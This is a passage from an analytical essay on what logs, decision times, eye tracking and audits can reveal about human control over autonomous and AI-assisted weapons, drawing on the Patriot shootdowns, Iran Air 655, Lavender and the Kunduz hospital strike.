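The operator may still have something to do after launch. Human Rights Watch told the Group that the draft text that states discussed in September 2026 included the ability to deactivate the weapon and an assurance that only a human could change its target and mission parameters. If the operator has a working link and up-to-date information, he can supervise the weapon and veto the attack, which makes an attention log more relevant, but if he has neither, he has nothing to supervise.

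One weapon can involve more than one of these jobs. An early version of the British missile Brimstone searched for its own targets within an area. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided version that would let a person pick the target. An investigator would have to know which mode a missile was in before deciding what its operator could have judged.

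### Whose judgment should the record cover?

All of this assumes that the operator's judgment matters most. Many American officials and some lawyers would say that the operator is only one of several people whose judgment matters.

In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States argues that people remain responsible throughout a weapon's life. Designers build it, legal advisers review it, commanders set the mission's limits, and operators monitor it and step in if necessary. To illustrate the flexibility the United States wants, Mako and Al-Thani say that a defence against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time than a weapon circling over a city.

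Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, develops the argument in a three-part series for the journal *International Law Studies* and summarises it in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Designers choose the training data and the screen layout, so they influence what the weapon recognises and what the operator notices. Commanders decide whether, where and for how long to use the weapon. By the time the operator sits down, other people have made many of the decisions that determine whether the attack will be lawful, and Trabucco thinks the operator in some ways has the least control of anyone.

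She gives an example in an article for the Modern War Institute. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and prompts its operators for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires two seconds later without an answer and kills six noncombatants.

An attention log would probably make this operator look good, since he was alert and thinking about the right question. But he didn't decide to fire, and a record of his gaze wouldn't show the judgment of the people who allowed the drone to do so. The investigator would need to find out who designed or configured the drone so that it could fire without an answer, and why a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

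The experience with cars supports Trabucco's argument. If NHTSA had studied only the drivers' attention in the Autopilot crashes, it would have missed how the system's design contributed to them.

The wording on a screen can also affect a decision. Trabucco points out that an operator may react differently to a 95% probability that the target is hostile than to a 5% probability that it is not, although the two figures mean the same thing. The log would not show how the operator would have decided with the other wording, but a designer could find out by testing both.

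Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, agree that design and training matter, but they argue that human control has to serve three purposes that a machine cannot fulfil by itself:

- **Catching errors.** Machines make mistakes that a person would easily spot. In tests, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches.
- **Accountability.** A court must be able to hold someone responsible. If a weapon picks the target itself, its commander may plausibly say that he could not have foreseen the strike, and its designers may say the same.
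- **Moral agency.** A person must make the decision to kill someone, because a machine cannot recognise the value of a life.

They criticise the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. Circumstances change after planning. If a commander sends a weapon to an empty crossroads at dawn and a wedding procession arrives at noon, only someone who is still watching and can stop the attack can take the procession into account.

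Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require a person to choose each target, with or without suggestions from software, unless states agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon. They suggest that a veto, the role most like supervising a car, might be enough only for weapons that defend against objects such as incoming missiles.

Article 36, the British campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, also emphasised the moment of attack, calling for a human operator to take a positive action to start each one. Trabucco objects that this would sacrifice the speed that makes autonomy useful. That is a real drawback, but the last person watching may still know something that the planners could not.

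How much the operator's judgment matters depends partly on the attack. If planners have studied a bridge for a week, they have probably done most of the judging, and the operator only has to check that nothing has changed. If software flagged a van two minutes ago, he may be the only person who has considered it. An operator's log would be incomplete in both cases, but it would still be relevant as long as he could affect the outcome.

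The American position has a weakness, because when many people share responsibility, each may rely on the others. Mako and Al-Thani, who present the position with some sympathy, accept that the Gaza war cast serious doubt on human oversight when software produces large numbers of targets. They warn that without stronger safeguards, including minimum review protocols, the flexible American standard could become a formality.

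### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for control, neither of which depends on who is sitting at the console. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from a single mind to a combination of people and machines.

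**Tracking** means that the whole system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the facts or the reasons had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves in the pictures had snow behind them. It was tracking the snow rather than the wolves, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

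**Tracing** means that investigators can follow responsibility for the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system, even if that person acted much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, that person would be responsible instead.

Researchers have applied both conditions to cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, says a car tracks its driver's reasons if it acts in line with them at several levels, from obeying regulations and getting home to overtaking and steering. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends less on who operates the controls than on whether the car's behaviour fits those reasons.

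A car can therefore track a driver's reasons when their hands are off the wheel, and fail to track them when they are gripping it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) turned the two conditions into properties engineers could design for, and George and colleagues based their questionnaire on them. Their participants felt less in control when the car resisted their steering. A torque sensor might have rated these drivers as highly engaged while the car wasn't responding to what they wanted.

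The example of the weapon approaching the parked lorry shows what an attention log could contribute. Suppose no bus appears and the weapon destroys the lorry. The log shows that the operator watched the lorry for the whole last minute with his hand near the abort button.

To find out whether the system was tracking his reason for sparing civilians, an investigator would need to know two things:

- With no bus there, the weapon would strike the lorry.
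- With a bus there, the weapon would turn away.

The attack shows only that the first is true. The operator's gaze makes it more likely that he would have seen a bus, but not that he would have aborted the attack, or that the weapon would have responded to the command. Testers could find out by running trials in which a bus sometimes appears.

If a bus had appeared during the real attack, the log would be more informative. It might show that his eyes moved to the bus and he pressed the button two seconds later, and the video might show the weapon turning away. That would be good evidence of tracking on one occasion, though he might have aborted because the video had started to break up. If he had pressed the button and the weapon had struck anyway, tracking would have failed, however attentive he was.

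For tracing, the log could show that a particular operator was at the console, awake, with a working abort button, which helps connect him to the strike. It would not show whether he knew that the weapon took four seconds to respond, or whether he thought his commander was responsible for calling off the attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an operator should also check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, as a pilot should check an aircraft before flying it, and that designers must make this check possible. An attention log that starts when the weapon launches would not record this check. It also would not show why a check had no chance of succeeding. If a commander had told the operator to watch six weapons at once, or a designer had hidden the abort button in a menu, the evidence would be in a duty roster or a design file.

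## What can a record show when the decision takes seconds?

A log that records only how long an approval took doesn't show why the operator had only seconds to decide. A missile may have been flying towards him, so that waiting could have killed the people he was there to protect. Or his commander may have wanted so many targets approved each day that nobody could spend long on any of them. The enemy at least partly sets the first limit, but the second is a policy that the commander could change by assigning more reviewers or approving fewer attacks.

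### One minute in a Patriot battery

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.

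The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Puscas's figure for the Patriot incidents is shorter, at ten seconds, perhaps because it covers only the last chance to veto.

MIT Technology Review explained that Patriot operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An eye tracker would probably have shown this crew looking at the relevant icon, but the icon misidentified the aircraft. The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radar signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

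The battery sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

RAF investigators worked this out from the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage and statements by British and American witnesses. They could establish a good deal about the machines, but the summary's account of the crew's judgment is mainly that they followed the rules of engagement and that Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It adds that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might have been the best check available, but their training discouraged it. Part of the time pressure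 can come from policy, even when a threat seems to leave only a minute.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The three opinions were probably not independent, because the command centre acted on what the batteries reported and both batteries used the same kind of system. A log showing that three teams agreed would therefore look more reassuring than it should. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary of the inquiry did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet.

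The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined these incidents and one in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", though it could still identify broader problems, such as a largely automatic operating procedure. That procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

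Those units destroyed or probably destroyed all nine missiles, which is the main argument for a fast, automatic defence. However, Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft. He studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory and warned against putting too much blame on the operators. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. A record of the minute in which the crew made their decision would therefore be hard to interpret without their training file. If nobody had told them that the icon could be wrong, their failure to question it is weak evidence of how carefully they were thinking.

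### The altitude of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed everyone on board, some 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares what the crew reported with what the ship's Aegis combat system recorded.

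Senior officers gave different figures even for the time available. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, calculated that the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, counted about four minutes but thought that Rogers really had less than one minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten nautical miles. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote "less than 5 minutes".

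Rogers could not give the airliner all that time. He was concentrating on the gunboats, one of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell to the operations room floor. A log entry of "3 minutes 40 seconds" would be accurate but greatly overstate how long he had to think.

The first serious mistake was about the aircraft's identity. About three minutes after take-off, an operator reported an IFF signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The tapes show the airliner transmitting only its ordinary code. The operator had selected the aircraft as it left the runway, but for almost 90 seconds he did not move the zone where his equipment picked up replies. The zone stayed near the airport, so he probably did see the signal, but from another source, possibly a military aircraft on the ground.

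The second mistake was about altitude. The captain received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates on an internal voice circuit, reported that it was descending, although the tapes show that it climbed all the way. The reported descent made it look like a fighter starting an attack.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that crew members recalled |
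|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft; 7,800 ft; 7,000–8,000 ft; 6,000–7,000 ft |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

One man reported both altitudes, 12,000 feet at 25 miles and 7,800 feet at ten. He remembered the aircraft descending when it had been climbing. Of the second figure he said, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The tapes did contain a reading of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced another crew member's memory of the figure to it. The reading came 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the aircraft fell towards the sea.

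Puscas attributes the false impression to a badly designed display. The inquiry offers some support for this, because the large shared screens could not show altitude in real time and officers had to look down at a small readout on their own consoles. But the readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the aircraft approached, or called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Crowe wrote that the investigation had never satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data.

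The tapes mattered a great deal to the public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe had first told the press the plane was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet. The ship's message on the day of the attack gave 7,800 feet and descending. Several witnesses would have supported that version in good faith. But some crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, remembered the aircraft climbing, so without the tapes investigators would have had to choose between two sets of memories.

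The tapes were much less useful for establishing how Rogers decided. Analysts could reconstruct what many operators had done at their consoles, but they could not extract the data from his position or those of two senior officers. When an officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The tapes of radar and console data could not have captured that gesture. Even a video would not have shown whether he considered the warning or was only signaling that he had heard it.

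Two senior reviewers with the same evidence disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, given the other uncertainties and the time left. Only 20 to 30 seconds separated the first report of a descent from that decision. Even with a recording that could prove the report false, reviewers could not tell what Rogers would have done without it.

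The Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted software that was wrong, while officers on the Vincennes trusted a colleague's spoken report even though the computer's altitude data were right. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. He could have checked the altitude on his console, and Crist believed that doing so would have shown the mistake at once. To be useful in both cases, a record would need to preserve what each source reported and which of them the operator relied on, because a record of his attentiveness alone would not distinguish the cases.

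### Twenty seconds for a name on a list

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on an Israeli system called Lavender for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him that Lavender used surveillance data to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing. One said that he handled dozens of names a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

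According to these officers, the 20 seconds were mainly for confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. That check would reveal a mistake only when the software had marked a woman. The officers also said that the army knew from a manual check of several hundred names that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

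The two accounts conflict about what the software did, but less directly about the 20 seconds, because officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. If the software stored how long each officer had a file open, that record would be good evidence of whether they skipped it. It would also be more reliable than anyone's memory, since the crew of the Vincennes sincerely misremembered numbers that were only days old. No such data are public, so the 20 seconds remains a serious allegation by several insiders that outsiders cannot verify.

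Unlike the Patriot crew, these officers faced no immediate attack from the person whose file they were reviewing. If the account is right, their superiors set the pace. The fast pace may not have saved much time. Suppose an officer reviewed 50 names a day. That would take about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, or an hour and 40 minutes at two minutes each. He surely had other work, and some targets may have been about to move, but the longer reviews would have fitted into a shift.

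Much less is known about human review in the American war with Iran. The reported pace of nearly 1,000 targets on the first day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Half an hour of review by one person per target would have taken about 500 hours, which 63 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon could staff such a team, and some of the targets may have been studied for months before the war. A handful of officers may instead have clicked through them. A duty roster and the time each reviewer spent on each target would distinguish a fully staffed review from a cursory one.

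### What five checks would cost

A time budget can show whether a review was possible at all. Suppose an armed force requires an officer to check five things before he approves a strike on a person:

- that the name, photograph and phone belong to the same man;
- that the evidence for his role in the armed group is sound;
- that he is in the building now;
- who else is there;
- whether a later hour or a smaller weapon would spare them.

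Suppose also that each of the five checks takes at least 15 seconds. This number is invented, and a real check of who lives in a building could take hours. The shortest possible review is then 75 seconds. An officer who approves after 20 seconds could have finished one check and started another, but could not have done all five.

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. All five checks would fit into 20 seconds only if each took four seconds or less. In general, a full review is impossible if

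*time spent < the sum of the shortest possible times for each check*

The force would have to measure those times on its fastest competent officers, because judging everyone against the average would wrongly condemn people who are simply quick.

The inequality rules out a full review only within the recorded window. The officer may have studied the file that morning, or a colleague may have done three of the checks and left him the other two. Anyone who makes this defence should be able to point to another record, such as the colleague's signed assessment or a log of the earlier session in which the officer opened the file. If no such record exists, the short duration is strong evidence that the review was incomplete.

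A long duration shows only that a full review was possible. An officer who takes four minutes has had time for all five checks, but he may have spent it on the photograph or on a personal call. A short duration can still disprove a full review, though publishing the minimum time would weaken this test, much as enforcing a dwell timer would.

A short decision time also does not prove that someone failed to make the check that mattered. An officer on the Vincennes could have seen that the airliner was climbing by glancing at a readout twice, a few seconds apart. He had time for that, though not to resolve every doubt about the aircraft. When a real threat limits the time, an investigator should ask which checks were still possible and most likely to change the decision, then look for evidence of them. Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, which would have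 made the check on the Vincennes almost instantaneous.

### Sharkey's case against the short veto

Noel Sharkey's scale of human control has five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
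5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey considers the fourth level unacceptable. His psychological argument uses Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think fast, they suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, tend to confirm what they already believe, and ignore missing evidence. These habits serve people well in routine tasks, but an operator with a short veto window can rely on little else, just when he most needs to doubt the machine. The Vincennes crew had no veto window, because the ship could not fire until Rogers turned a key, but several of these habits seem to appear in their reports. They saw hostile intent in an aircraft on a normal climb and gave little weight to the absence of radar signals that a fighter might have emitted.

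He also argues from humanitarian law, which presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. But if an operator with a veto is still in doubt when the time runs out, the weapon fires.

Defenders of the veto can reply that no slower arrangement would stop a volley of missiles, and that a person with ten seconds may still catch an obvious mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that a veto might be enough against incoming missiles and other objects. This seems a sensible compromise, but it protects people only if the weapon can detect when there are people inside an object, and the Patriot software had classified the crewed Tornado as a missile.

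The levels alone do not settle how much control a person had. On the officers' account, Lavender formally worked at the third level, because someone had to approve each name, yet 20 seconds leaves little more room for doubt than a veto would. To apply Sharkey's standard, an investigator would need a record of:

- the level at which the system was operating;
- how long the operator had, and who or what set that limit;
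- what he could see during that time, including any conflicting data;
- how many other decisions he was handling at once;
- whether he could suspend the attack, and what would happen if he did nothing.

A record of a decision made in seconds could show that the operator had no time to deliberate. If he let the decision window expire, the record would still not show whether he had agreed with the machine or had not finished thinking.

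### Judging before the attack

A person who cannot deliberate in the seconds available might do so beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what treatment she wants in case she later becomes unable to decide. A commander would authorise what a weapon may do in future circumstances while he can still consult experts and think without pressure.

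The directive would depend on long preparation, which Devitt calls advance control planning. Decision-makers would work with the system in development, simulations, exercises and trials until they had good reason to believe that it could identify legitimate targets. If the system acts too fast for people to follow, a simulation would slow it down so that they could work through each decision. Simulations would also speed up long, uneventful missions, because people lose concentration when almost nothing happens. The chapter proposes a method and leaves the legal limits of any particular directive to be worked out.

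One weakness of the medical comparison is that a patient decides what doctors may do to her own body, whereas a commander decides which other people a weapon may kill, and they have not consented. Either kind of directive can also be applied in a situation its author did not foresee.

The Patriot's settings already worked somewhat like a crude directive. Before the war, people had decided which flight profiles would count as an anti-radiation missile and when a crew could fire in self-defence. The crew applied those decisions correctly and killed two allies. Better planning might have exposed the problem, since the RAF's inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. But a directive that relies on the machine's classification can still lead a crew to fire on the wrong target when that classification is wrong.

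A directive might have helped on the Vincennes if it had forbidden the ship to fire on an aircraft that was climbing inside a civil air corridor and transmitting only an ordinary IFF code, unless there was separate evidence of an attack. According to the Aegis data, the aircraft met all of those conditions. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But the same rule could have led to deaths if an Iranian fighter had flown like an airliner to get close, which the Navy considered possible. Choosing between these risks is a large part of the judgment, and a commander could do it better in an office the month before than during a gun battle.

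An investigator would need two records to assess a decision of this kind. The first would cover the planning:

- the exact text and version of the directive, with its author and the date it expires;
- the threats, civilians and surroundings that the author assumed;
- the simulations he saw, including those in which the weapon failed;
- objections from lawyers, engineers or operators, and how he answered them;
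- the place, period and types of target that he authorised.

The second would come from the weapon and the people using it. It would have to show that the circumstances matched the directive when the weapon fired, that its software and settings were the ones the commander had tested, and that someone had checked for changes before activating it. Without this, a carefully reasoned directive could be used to justify an attack that its author never considered. A commander could also game the planning record by signing a long document that his staff had written. Minutes showing that he changed a limit after seeing a failed simulation would be better evidence than his signature.

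Devitt also suggests that an autonomous platform's logbook could compress uneventful periods and highlight change or ambiguity. That would help a person follow a mission lasting weeks, but keeping only the shortened version would be risky. A computer would not have flagged the steady climb of Iran Air 655 as an event, yet investigators needed every reading of it. The logbook could give the operator a summary while the system stored the full data separately.

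## Would enough usable data survive combat?

The full data is worth keeping only if someone can later recover it and find out what happened. With cars, investigators can usually do both. Many drivers make similar trips, so an analyst can work out what ordinary supervision looks like. The sensors stay in one place in a sheltered cabin. After a crash, the car normally ends up in a garage or scrapyard, where an investigator can read its memory, and nobody disputes that it crashed. Even so, NHTSA set aside 131 of its 956 Autopilot crashes for lack of information.

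Attacks are rarely that similar. An officer may consider a bridge on Monday and a van on Tuesday, and an analyst would struggle to define a normal gaze pattern across the two. Officers who approve dozens of similar targets a day produce comparable records, so high-volume targeting meets this condition better than rare engagements do.

### Tracking eyes in vehicles and behind masks

Some operators work in easier conditions than drivers do. A drone crew in a ground station sits still under steady light, so an eye tracker should work about as well there as in an office. Conditions are much worse for gunners in vehicles, aircrew, and soldiers who control a weapon from a tablet in a trench.

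When a vehicle lurches, the operator's head can move out of view of a camera fixed to the console. A head-worn tracker keeps the eyes in view, but it can slip. For *The impact of slippage on the data quality of head-worn eye trackers* (2020), Niehorster and colleagues had people talk, make facial expressions and shift the device. Two of the four set-ups stayed accurate, but in the other two, talking and facial expressions alone added 0.8 to 3.1 degrees of error. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 3.1 degrees is just over three centimetres, so the log might show an officer reading the estimate of civilians when he was looking at the button beside it.

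Driver trackers can work in the dark because infrared lamps light the driver's face. Many night-vision goggles pick up near-infrared light, so in combat the same lamps could dazzle a colleague or reveal the crew's position to an enemy. If the operator wears goggles, the tracker would have to fit inside them. A gas mask hides the features that software uses to work out head pose, and its lenses can mist over. Laser-protective lenses may block the tracker's infrared light altogether. Some fighter pilots' helmets track where the head is pointing, but not necessarily where the eyes are looking.

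No armed force seems to have published how much gaze data its eye trackers lose in combat. An average would be misleading, because a tracker that works for 95% of a ten-hour patrol still loses 30 minutes, and those are likely to be the minutes when the vehicle is swerving and the crew is shooting.

### Jamming, lost equipment and clocks

A unit could send its data to headquarters continuously, but an enemy may jam the link, and transmitting can give away the unit's position. Limited bandwidth also makes it easier to send gaze data than video of the operator's screen, though the gaze data is weaker evidence. If an eye tracker takes 60 measurements a second at 20 bytes each, it produces about 4 megabytes an hour, while a modest screen video might need 2,250. A poor link of 100 kilobits a second carries 45 megabytes an hour, so it could send all of the gaze data but almost none of the video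 showing what the operator was looking at.

Data stored on a vehicle may be lost with it, and the missing files would then come disproportionately from the engagements that went worst. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it strikes, so only the data it has already transmitted survive. If an enemy captures the equipment, a log of what operators check before firing would help the enemy deceive them. Armed forces therefore have good reason to encrypt such logs or let crews erase them in an emergency.

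The clocks behind the surviving records also have to match. Suppose the console's log shows that the operator pressed the abort button at 14:02:10, and the weapon's log shows that the weapon passed the point of no return at 14:02:11. The operator seems to have pressed the button a second before the deadline, but if the weapon's clock was two seconds fast, he pressed it a second too late. Many military systems set their clocks by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam, and an ordinary computer clock can drift by a second or two a day if it isn't corrected. Investigators can line up two logs if both recorded the same event, such as a radio call, but a gaze log contains no such event unless its designers put one in.

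### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds in just over half an hour. They mistook it for a Taliban-held compound about 400 metres away that Afghan forces were on their way to raid.

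Equipment failures contributed to the mistake. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, so the crew had no briefing or charts of protected sites. A headquarters officer emailed them the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed. The crew could no longer transmit video or exchange emails and electronic messages, according to an American statement on the website of the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2015). Investigators later examined the crew's computer and found from the email's time stamp that it had arrived on 4 October, the day after the attack.

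The American commander on the ground asked for the strike through a controller, who spoke to the crew by radio. Neither man could see the target. The controller's team also lacked the batteries to run a device whose name is redacted in the published report. It was apparently a receiver for the aircraft's video. Headquarters had a drone over the city, but staff had misunderstood which building the Afghans meant to raid, and the drone was watching a prison elsewhere.

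The controller had given the crew the correct coordinates. But the aircraft was flying a wide orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less precise, and they pointed at an empty field. The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital. Later they flew directly overhead and entered the coordinates again, and the sensor settled on the right building. One of the sensor operators told the others, but the navigator did not tell the controller. The crew then asked for a description and was told that the compound had an arched gate on its north side. The hospital had a covered gate there and the real target did not, so the crew went back to treating the hospital as the target.

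Because the gunship landed safely, investigators had its sensor video, radio traffic and the crew's intercom conversation. An attention log would have added little, since the crew had plainly been watching. The intercom recording was more useful because it included a sensor operator's doubts about the target and his complaint that the controller was "being very vague".

The recordings also contradicted the ground commander, who said that when he authorised the strike he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near the target. The gunship's video showed the convoy still beside the airfield, about 9 kilometres away, with nobody shooting at it. Separate tracking data put the distance at 7.4 kilometres. The longer figure may follow the road, but both place the convoy too far from the target to fit the commander's account.

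However, the first officer to review the recording, together with a lawyer, believed the crew had followed the correct procedure. They could hear a request, a confirmation of the building and a clearance to fire. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the later team also interviewed more than 65 witnesses and visited the site. It concluded that the personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. An automated check for the required steps would probably have given the same result as the first review.

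Even this record had gaps. A minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody acknowledged them. The audio was so garbled that investigators had to listen again and attribute the call to a different speaker in the transcript.

MSF based its initial review of the attack on staff debriefings, satellite images, emails and phone records. Its general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack appeared to be "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy". He added that MSF had no view from the cockpit and did not know what had happened in the chain of command. Phone records and satellite images could not have settled whether anyone in the crew or the ground force knew the building was a hospital. The American investigators, who had the cockpit recordings, concluded that nobody in either group knew.

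The two sides also disagree about how long the attack lasted. According to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015), the Pentagon at first said 29 minutes and MSF said more than an hour. U.S. Central Command says the firing ended at about 2:38 am, but My Central Oregon, a local news site, cites a text message from MSF at 2:56 asking for the air strikes to stop. The message is good evidence that its sender thought the attack was still going on, but he could have been wrong, because the hospital was burning and the gunship had stayed overhead. The recorder is probably more reliable about when the guns stopped, provided that its clock was right.

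### Who finds out that the target was wrong?

The American military learned of its mistake in Kunduz quickly because the victims knew whom to call. MSF had given American officers the hospital's coordinates in advance, and its staff began phoning them 11 minutes after the first shot. A family in a house 400 metres away would have had no number to call. U.S. Central Command also relied mainly on MSF for the death toll, which rose from at least 30 to 42. Central Command did not independently verify the figures.

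The attacker usually makes the assessment, often from the air. Video can show a collapsed roof but rarely who was under it. The assessors may also rely on the intelligence that led to the strike. If an informant wrongly said a house was a bomb factory, the officer who approves the attack and the analyst who reviews it may both believe him.

In September 2015, a coalition air strike in Mosul killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew at home, and the coalition posted a video of it online as the destruction of a car-bomb facility. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal told his story in *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation. They visited nearly 150 air strike sites in northern Iraq and found that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A civilian death does not by itself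 prove that an officer chose the wrong target, because the law allows some incidental harm. But an analyst who used the coalition's own assessments as ground truth would have marked the Razzo strike as a success, and might have treated its attention log as an example of good supervision.

### What thirty clean cases prove

Suppose an armed force can establish the truth in some cases, and independent auditors examine 30 approvals and find no failures, meaning attacks on the wrong target. If the true failure rate were 10%, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures about 4% of the time.

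Statisticians usually ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became a 5% fluke. If the rate is *p* and the *n* cases are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 30 cases, the bound is 10%, or 9.5% by the exact calculation. The true rate may be far lower, but 30 cases are too few to show it.

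Rare engagements may never supply enough cases. If a missile-defence crew fires three times a year, it will take ten years to collect 30 cases, and by then the software and most of the crew will have changed. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in Iraq hit friendly aircraft. If the engagements were independent, the underlying rate of such hits could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Even if none had hit friendly aircraft, the upper bound would have been about 24%.

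High-volume targeting solves the problem of numbers. A force that approves 1,000 targets a day could audit 300 of them, and if it found no failures, the formula would give an upper bound of 1%. But the formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they would recognise only a fraction *d*, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*):

| Cases audited, no failures found | Share of failures that auditors would recognise | Upper bound on the failure rate |
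|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 10% |
| 300 | 100% | 1% |
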